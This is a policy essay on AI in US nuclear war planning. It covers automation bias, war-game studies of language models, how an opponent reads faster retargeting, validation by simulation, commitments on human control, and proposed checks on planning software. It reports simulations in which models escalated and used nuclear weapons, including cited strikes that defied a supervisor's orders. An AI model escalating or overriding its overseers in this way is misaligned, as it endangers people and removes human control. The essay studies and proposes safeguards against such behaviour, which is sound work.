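Most proposals for AI in nuclear planning still have an officer review the software's recommendations. The value of that review depends on how often the officer notices bad recommendations. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly "automation bias."

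*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students watched gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but occasionally failed. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

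*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a military setting and a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory AI course for planners might therefore do more harm than good.

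Suppose a program proposes 1,000 changes to the plan and ten of them are wrong. An officer who catches 60 per cent of errors lets four through, while one who catches 97 per cent will usually let none through. The students' results can't establish the rate for nuclear planners, who have more training and work in teams. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that officials could come to rely on an AI adviser so heavily that they carry out its proposals with minimal thought, leaving it in control in practice.

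STRATCOM could measure how often its officers catch the program's mistakes by inserting known errors into its proposals during exercises and counting how many the officers find. It could also use records of ordinary work to check how much time officers have to review each change. If they approve 500 changes in an hour and reject none, they have had about seven seconds for each.

Supporters of decision aids argue that people also make mistakes without them, so the fair comparison is between an officer with the software and an officer alone. An aid that prevents 50 errors and causes ten improves the plan if all the errors are about equally serious. In a nuclear plan they are not, and one error caused by the aid could matter more than all the small ones it prevents. Exercises should therefore record which errors got through as well as how many.

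### Language models in simulated crises

There is no public evidence that language models write US nuclear attack options. Staff could still use one to summarise a crisis or compare options, and the model's tendencies might then affect what the President reads. Researchers have studied those tendencies by having models play national leaders in fictional crises.

| Study | Models | Size | Main result |
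|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | 150 simulations | Sudden escalation, and rare nuclear attacks by most of the models that used them |
| Payne, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | Tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Eight US and Chinese models | About 380,000 answers | Nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers about crises, but low consistency |

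The models that Rivera and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations per model in each of three starting situations. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn.

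GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions or less, and GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent. The researchers called their study a proof of concept and said the wording of the prompts had probably affected the results. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 later models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

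Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

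At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the simulation's accident rule raised it to the maximum. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text says several times that it did not.)

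GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look restrained. Payne acknowledges that the games with time limits also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. A model that conceded would normally lose territory, so the absence of concessions may be due as much to the scoring as to the models. The game also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, which invited the model playing that leader to behave that way. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports on a game between two AI-played nuclear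 powers with a border dispute, argues that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation. It could be the training, the prompt or the rules, and each would need a different remedy.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of the long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of the scenarios five times, with the options in a different order each time. In the escalation scenarios, the models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, but they chose to threaten to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

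The five answers all matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked only once would have seen one confident answer and no sign of the disagreement. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

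The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use much more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. They had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models were more aggressive or less consistent than experts would have been.

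Defenders of language models say users can control much of this behaviour. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding an instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

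Their evidence comes from one model and ten runs for each change. The escalation score also did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. If adding fewer than 50 words can halve the score, adding other words may raise it. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear options by eight percentage points. Lowering the temperature may only hide the problem, because the model will give the same answer more often whether or not it is good.

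None of these studies tested a model with a planning staff's data, instructions and reviewers, so their percentages do not predict what would happen at STRATCOM. They do suggest that a reviewer can check a model by asking it the same question many times, reordering the options, changing the country and adding a deadline. If the recommendation changes when nothing relevant has changed, planners should not use it to choose between options.

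### How faster retargeting looks to an opponent

A plan can also fail when the software works as intended. A country with mobile missiles relies on movement to keep some of them safe from a first strike. If it learns that the United States can find a launcher and retarget a missile within minutes, it may conclude that the purpose is to destroy its missiles before it can use them. In a crisis it might then disperse its launchers early, allow local commanders to fire them, or launch on the first warning of an attack. Each of these steps makes an accidental war more likely.

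Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, that an opponent's exaggerated belief in what AI can do could be destabilising by itself.

Suppose that an opponent has 100 mobile launchers, and that faster retargeting raises the chance of destroying each from 50 to 90 per cent. An American President would still have a strong reason not to attack, because he or she could expect about ten launchers to survive. If the risks were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.003 per cent. But the opponent would see its expected surviving force fall from 50 launchers to ten. It may doubt that the missiles from ten launchers could get past American defences, and so become more afraid of an attack.

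The historical evidence is indirect. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the tension of 1983 and concluded that Soviet leaders may have genuinely feared an American surprise attack. Historians still dispute how serious that fear was, and retargeting software contributed little to it, if anything. But the case shows that American officials could misjudge how threatening their own forces looked.

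The reasoning behind flexible response, however, favors faster planning. An enemy has less reason to hold back from a small nuclear strike if it expects a President with only large attack options to do nothing in response. According to GAO, US policy held that deterrence requires the ability to respond "at a scope and level of our choice". Faster planning could give the President a smaller option suited to the actual attack, and might also leave more time before the President has to decide.

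US policy has included both flexible response and strategic stability for decades. GAO lists both among the policy's objectives and defines strategic stability as a condition in which no country feels pressure to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. Damage expectancy measures neither objective, so when a change in retargeting raises expected damage but reduces stability, as it can, the planning software will report only the increase in expected damage.

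The same software can plan a limited strike on one airfield or a search for every mobile launcher, so an opponent cannot tell its purpose from its speed. Sensors, the number of accurate weapons and the way forces exercise are better evidence of that purpose. A reviewer could ask which kind of planning the new software speeds up most, and whether intelligence analysts have assessed how the opponent would interpret it. The danger is greater when the opponent's force is small, because losing the same number of launchers would leave fewer for retaliation. Neither side of the dispute over flexible plans can prove its case from Cold War history, since deterrence may have worked because of those plans or in spite of them.

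### Testing a plan without a war

Planners cannot validate a nuclear war plan the way engineers validate a weather model, by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. The United States used two nuclear weapons in 1945, against an enemy that had none, and no country has carried out anything like a SIOP. The services test missiles, crews practise receiving orders, and analysts have data from past nuclear explosions. This evidence covers parts of the plan separately and cannot show how they would work together during an attack, or what the enemy would do.

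For several decades, planners filled part of that gap with a simulated enemy. *The RISOP is Dead* (Kristensen, 2008) describes the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan (RISOP), a hypothetical Soviet and later Russian plan for attacking the United States. American officers wrote it from intelligence about Russian forces and doctrine, updated it along with the SIOP, and ran the two plans against each other in computer simulations.

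Officials described the RISOP as one of many plausible courses of action, not as a judgement about Russia's most likely intentions. Kristensen thinks it was probably still their best estimate of the Russian threat, since planners would have had little interest in testing the SIOP against anything else.

| A simulation can test | It cannot establish |
|---|---|
| How many US weapons would survive a specified attack | Whether the enemy would attack in that way |
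| Whether one explosion would interfere with a later mission | Whether the hardness and reliability figures are correct |
| How much the results vary with chance | Whether enemy leaders would stop after a limited strike |
| Whether planners can replace specified losses in time | Whether they could do so during a real attack |

The third row became an official requirement in December 2004, when new guidance required STRATCOM to check its standard damage model, which gives one fixed result, against a broader analysis that allows for chance. The difference matters for a small option, such as the earlier example of ten targets, each with a 60 per cent chance of success. A fixed calculation gives six successes. If the risks are independent, a simulation that draws a random result for each target, repeated thousands of times, will show four successes or fewer in about one run in six.

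The test was also partly circular. According to Kristensen, planners used the RISOP to calculate the probability that US weapons would survive until launch, which is part of damage expectancy. If the RISOP's imagined Russian attack was too weak, the SIOP would look better in both the damage estimate and the war game, so agreement between the two would not be independent evidence.

The officers who wrote the American plan also had a motive to assume an enemy that suited it. When STRATCOM took over production of the RISOP from the Joint Staff in late 1996, a separate Red Planning Board remained, partly to make sure that STRATCOM did not "cook the books", in the words of a declassified briefing. The board was independent, but it let the RISOP go out of date, making no changes after 1998. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs cancelled the plan only in February 2005, more than three years after a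 Nuclear Posture Review had found that a nuclear conflict with Russia was "not expected". STRATCOM continued to produce similar analysis for a wider range of adversaries.

Language models could make it cheap to run thousands of games against many imagined enemies. Payne sees this as a valuable way to study crises, provided that researchers first find out where the models' reasoning matches that of people and where it differs. There are no real cases of nuclear use between great powers to compare the models with. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper on language models in strategic war games, that such games should not inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. An error in how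 the model represents war would then affect both the enemy's moves and the outcome, and would recur however many times the game was run.

Automated games can also be biased. Rivera and colleagues cite research from before language models which found that heavily computerised war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use than games with more human involvement. One suggested explanation is that the programs did not account for the non-material harms of war.

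War games are more useful for finding faults than for certifying a plan, because a plan that survives every attack planners try may still fail against one they didn't try. If a plausible enemy attack leaves an option without enough surviving weapons, planners know the option is flawed and can change it. A reviewer should therefore ask who designed the enemy's moves, whether those people were free to make the plan fail, and what planners changed the last time it failed.

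## Rules on human control and what they cover

Governments have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI. Such a promise can apply to the decision to use the weapons, the execution of that decision, or the planning beforehand. Few of the promises clearly cover planning, which is the stage where software that revises the war plan is used.

### What governments have promised

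In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This commitment is broader than most later ones because it covers "informing" the decision. A program that drafts attack options helps inform the President, so the commitment could cover it if officials considered the drafting "critical", a word the administration did not define. The review is executive policy, so a later President can change it without congressional approval.

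In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) reports that the United States, Britain and France made much the same promise in a joint 2022 paper, without mentioning AI. He adds that the State Department included the promise in a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven system.

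On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover planning or execution, and Shanahan describes it as nonbinding.

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI used in support of strategic deterrence should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. A program could choose every target in the plan without breaching that principle, as long as people carried out the President's order. Congress wrote the provision as a statement of policy, which normally creates no procedure or penalty.

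In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that contain AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Although the Assembly used the word "demands", resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

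The Assembly did not mention planning, so whether its demand covers planning depends on how nuclear command and control is defined. Shanahan writes that US doctrine counts planning as one of five functions of nuclear command and control, and treats nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the means of carrying them out. Under those definitions, the demand would probably cover STRATCOM's planning software. But the Assembly did not adopt those definitions, and the United States voted against the resolution.

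| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover planning? | Legal force | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision | Possibly, through "informing" | Executive policy | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Nonbinding statement | None |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the President's decisions | No | Statement of policy in a law | House 281–140 and Senate 85–14, on the whole act |
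| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Possibly; the Assembly did not define the systems | Recommendation | 118–9, with 44 abstentions |

Nine countries voted against the resolution: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

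Some of these governments had already made similar promises. The resolution cited both the US–China statement and the French and British policy, yet three of those four countries voted against it. Mexico, which proposed the resolution, had told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the text would create no new mechanism or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript), so the three countries were not rejecting inspections.

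Other governments explained their votes later, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not deal with what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear-weapon states that still rejected it. The US delegate referred to a joint statement France had delivered for the three Western nuclear powers.

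Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes a US warning about "centralized control over a critical technology". The US delegation was explaining its vote on a resolution about military AI in general, not resolution 80/23. A vote against resolution 80/23 is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to give up human control.

Later diplomacy has added little on planning. India told the disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the statement by Biden and Xi, this covers only the decision to use the weapons. The General Assembly had also called for common understandings at treaty meetings. The main such meeting of 2026, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation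 Treaty, ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports.

### Does a rule on launch decisions leave a gap?

Leaders may have to choose under time pressure from options that planners prepared earlier. If software increasingly shapes those options, and those options shape the choice, a rule that covers only the final decision leaves out much of what determines it. Shanahan makes a version of this argument, warning that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information and that they may not know AI helped produce it.

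In an invented case, a program finds four ways to attack a missile base:

| Option | Chance of destroying the base | Estimated civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 40,000 |
| B | 90% | 36,000 |
| C | 88% | 31,000 |
| D | 81% | 2,000 |

Suppose a program ranks nuclear attack options by damage expectancy, and staff show the President only the top three. The President considers them carefully and picks one, so a human has made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised. But the President might have preferred an option that staff left out because of a ranking rule no elected official had approved.

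How much time leaders would have for such a choice depends on the war. Shanahan notes that they might have only minutes when considering a launch on warning of an attack, but days or weeks in other situations. With days available, a President could ask whether there is a less destructive option, but planners would have to build any new option quickly, relying more on software and leaving less time for review. Prepared options are also part of the official design. Defence officials told GAO that President Bush's 2002 directive on nuclear planning identified scenarios for which planners had to have options ready.

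There is good evidence that older software influenced targeting, since a computer model was already placing aimpoints in 1991. There is less evidence that AI is increasing this influence. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or formal decision procedures, though he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". At present the gap in the rules concerns conventional software and human staff at least as much as AI.

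Staff officers shaped Presidents' choices long before computers did. A President who sees three options picked by a colonel may miss a fourth just as easily as one who sees three picked by software. Officials can question the colonel about the omission or read a conventional program's ranking rule. The important difference is that a learned model may have no such rule, so officials may be unable to find out why it left an option out.

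The argument holds for commitments that cover only the decision or its execution. It is weaker for the 2022 review, because officials could read its wording to include planning. Adding "planning" to the existing commitments would do little, because a command could claim human control whenever an officer started the program and signed the result. A useful rule would also have to specify which choices people must make themselves.

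### The reply that people already govern the plan

Defenders of the current system can point out that people govern planning from start to finish. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issue the guidance, military leaders approve the plan, and civilian officials review it. GAO described this system in 1991 and again in 2012, when officials said the process for producing guidance was virtually unchanged.

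According to the later account, STRATCOM sent its planning data to the Joint Staff and the military services for review. Officials told GAO that the President learned of significant changes to the plan or to the department's guidance, and a 2008 Pentagon memorandum required a briefing for White House officials after one revision. The auditors also read memoranda in which the Secretary's office had approved changes, so the evidence for civilian approval includes documents as well as interviews.

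But the auditors could not see much of what they were describing. In 1991 they saw neither the policy documents nor the details of the targeting plans, which GAO said limited its ability to verify that officials turned policy into attack options as they claimed. In 2012 the auditors obtained some policy documents and stockpile data, but the Pentagon again withheld the main guidance documents and the war plan. It gave them papers and briefings prepared to answer their questions, which GAO checked largely by interviewing officials from the organisations that had written them.

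GAO considered this enough to describe how the process had changed. It did not test whether the reviewers caught mistakes, which would have required access to the plan and a record of their corrections.

The 2012 account also shows that the Chairman's guidance could lag behind the Secretary's. The Secretary issued new guidance in May 2008, and Joint Staff officials said the Chairman's more detailed version, last issued in 2004, should have followed. They first delayed it for the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review and then put it on hold for new presidential guidance. After four years, planners' most detailed instructions were still older than the policy they were meant to carry out. GAO does not report any harm from the delay, and the differences between the documents may have been small. But a program that took its rules from the Chairman's document would have followed the 2004 version, and its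 output would not have shown that the rules were out of date.

Civilian review may also be too infrequent if software lets staff revise the plan faster. In 1991 civilian officials received two briefings in each 18-month planning cycle. A staff that revised the plan every week would make about 78 revisions in the same period. GAO describes maintenance cycles for minor changes during the year but does not mention civilian review of them.

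The excess targeting that Franklin Miller's team found around 1990 had built up under this system. Civilian officials did find the problem, which counts partly in the system's favour, but for most of the Cold War approving the finished plan had not been enough to reveal it.

The reply therefore shows that people set the plan's purpose and approve the result, but not that anyone outside the planning staff examines the target values, penalties and ranking rules used in between, where the software has the most influence.

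### Tests before the software enters service

The Federation of American Scientists memo, by a fellow in a part-time policy programme, proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in NC3 and in the care of nuclear warheads. STRATCOM would write it with two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

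Testers would measure how often a model invents facts, using data similar to what it would handle in use. They would also observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because they may miss errors they would otherwise catch. Testers would also attack the system as an enemy might, for instance by feeding it corrupted data. The memo also recommends that DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates work on weapons and warheads.

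These tests would go well beyond a promise to keep a human in the loop, because they would measure whether the human can do the job. Their weakness is that STRATCOM would help write the assessment, apply it and then use the software. The AI office would need the authority to stop a system that STRATCOM wanted to use, but the memo does not say the office would have that authority.

Shanahan proposes a simpler measure that would apply to each new nuclear option. National security leaders would require explicit disclosure of any generative AI, such as a language model, used in assessments that support the option's development. Otherwise, a summary written with a language model could pass through several offices and reach a planner who had no reason to suspect its origin.

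### Checks on each revision

A system that passes its tests can still produce a bad plan from bad inputs, so a reviewer could also demand five checks on every revision. These checks are inferences from how planning software works. Nobody cited here has proposed them as a set, though some have partial precedents.

**Human approval of values and constraints.** Before the program runs, an official with authority over policy should approve the target values, the limits on civilian harm, the size of the reserve and the rule for ranking options. RAND's 1982 airfield program offers a precedent, a "policy file" that targeting officers could not change. Shanahan also wants clear human-defined constraints on AI agents, which are programs that can act on their own. No official could seriously consider 2,000 separate target values, so planners might ask for approval by category. They could then run the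 program with slightly different values and bring the official only the targets whose weapons changed, perhaps 40 of them.

Every time a weapon is reassigned, a record should show the old and new targets, the reason for the change, who approved it, and the versions of the data, rules and software in use. It should also disclose any use of generative AI, as Shanahan recommends. In 1994 STRATCOM required a record of only the most recent three weeks, so an official who reviewed the plan once a year would have found most of that year's history missing.

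A second team should independently recalculate the allocation from a frozen copy of the same inputs, using software written by different programmers. Different assignments can have equal scores, so the team should compare the two plans' scores, not their assignments, and check both plans for broken constraints. If STRATCOM's plan scores 13.3 and the second team's scores 13.9, STRATCOM's program may contain an error or be following an undisclosed rule. The Joint Staff could run this check, since it already receives planning data for review. Recalculation would not catch a wrong estimate of a target's hardness, because both teams would use the same estimate.

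The UN General Assembly expressed concern that AI could shorten the time for action and response, but it did not propose a minimum review time. Planners could derive one from exercises like those in the Federation of American Scientists memo. For example, if officers need three minutes to check a change reliably, two officers splitting 200 changes would need five hours. If a crisis left only two hours, they could check 80, and the command should limit the revision to the 80 most important changes instead of shortening each check. When leaders have only minutes, they do not have time for a safe revision and should choose from the options already in force.

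Planners need a usable earlier plan to return to if they find a serious error after a revision takes effect. A backup file is not enough, because the missiles and crews also need the earlier missions. When the Air Force loaded a new SIOP into its missiles early and switched to it later, the old plan stayed usable until the switch. Keeping the old missions available for a while after the switch would extend this protection, as far as the missiles' memory allowed. Planners would have to test the earlier plan regularly, since some of its weapons may have left service. They should also update it to reflect any later decision to remove a target. Otherwise, returning to it could put a weapon back on a site that officials had since ruled out because of the danger to a nearby town.
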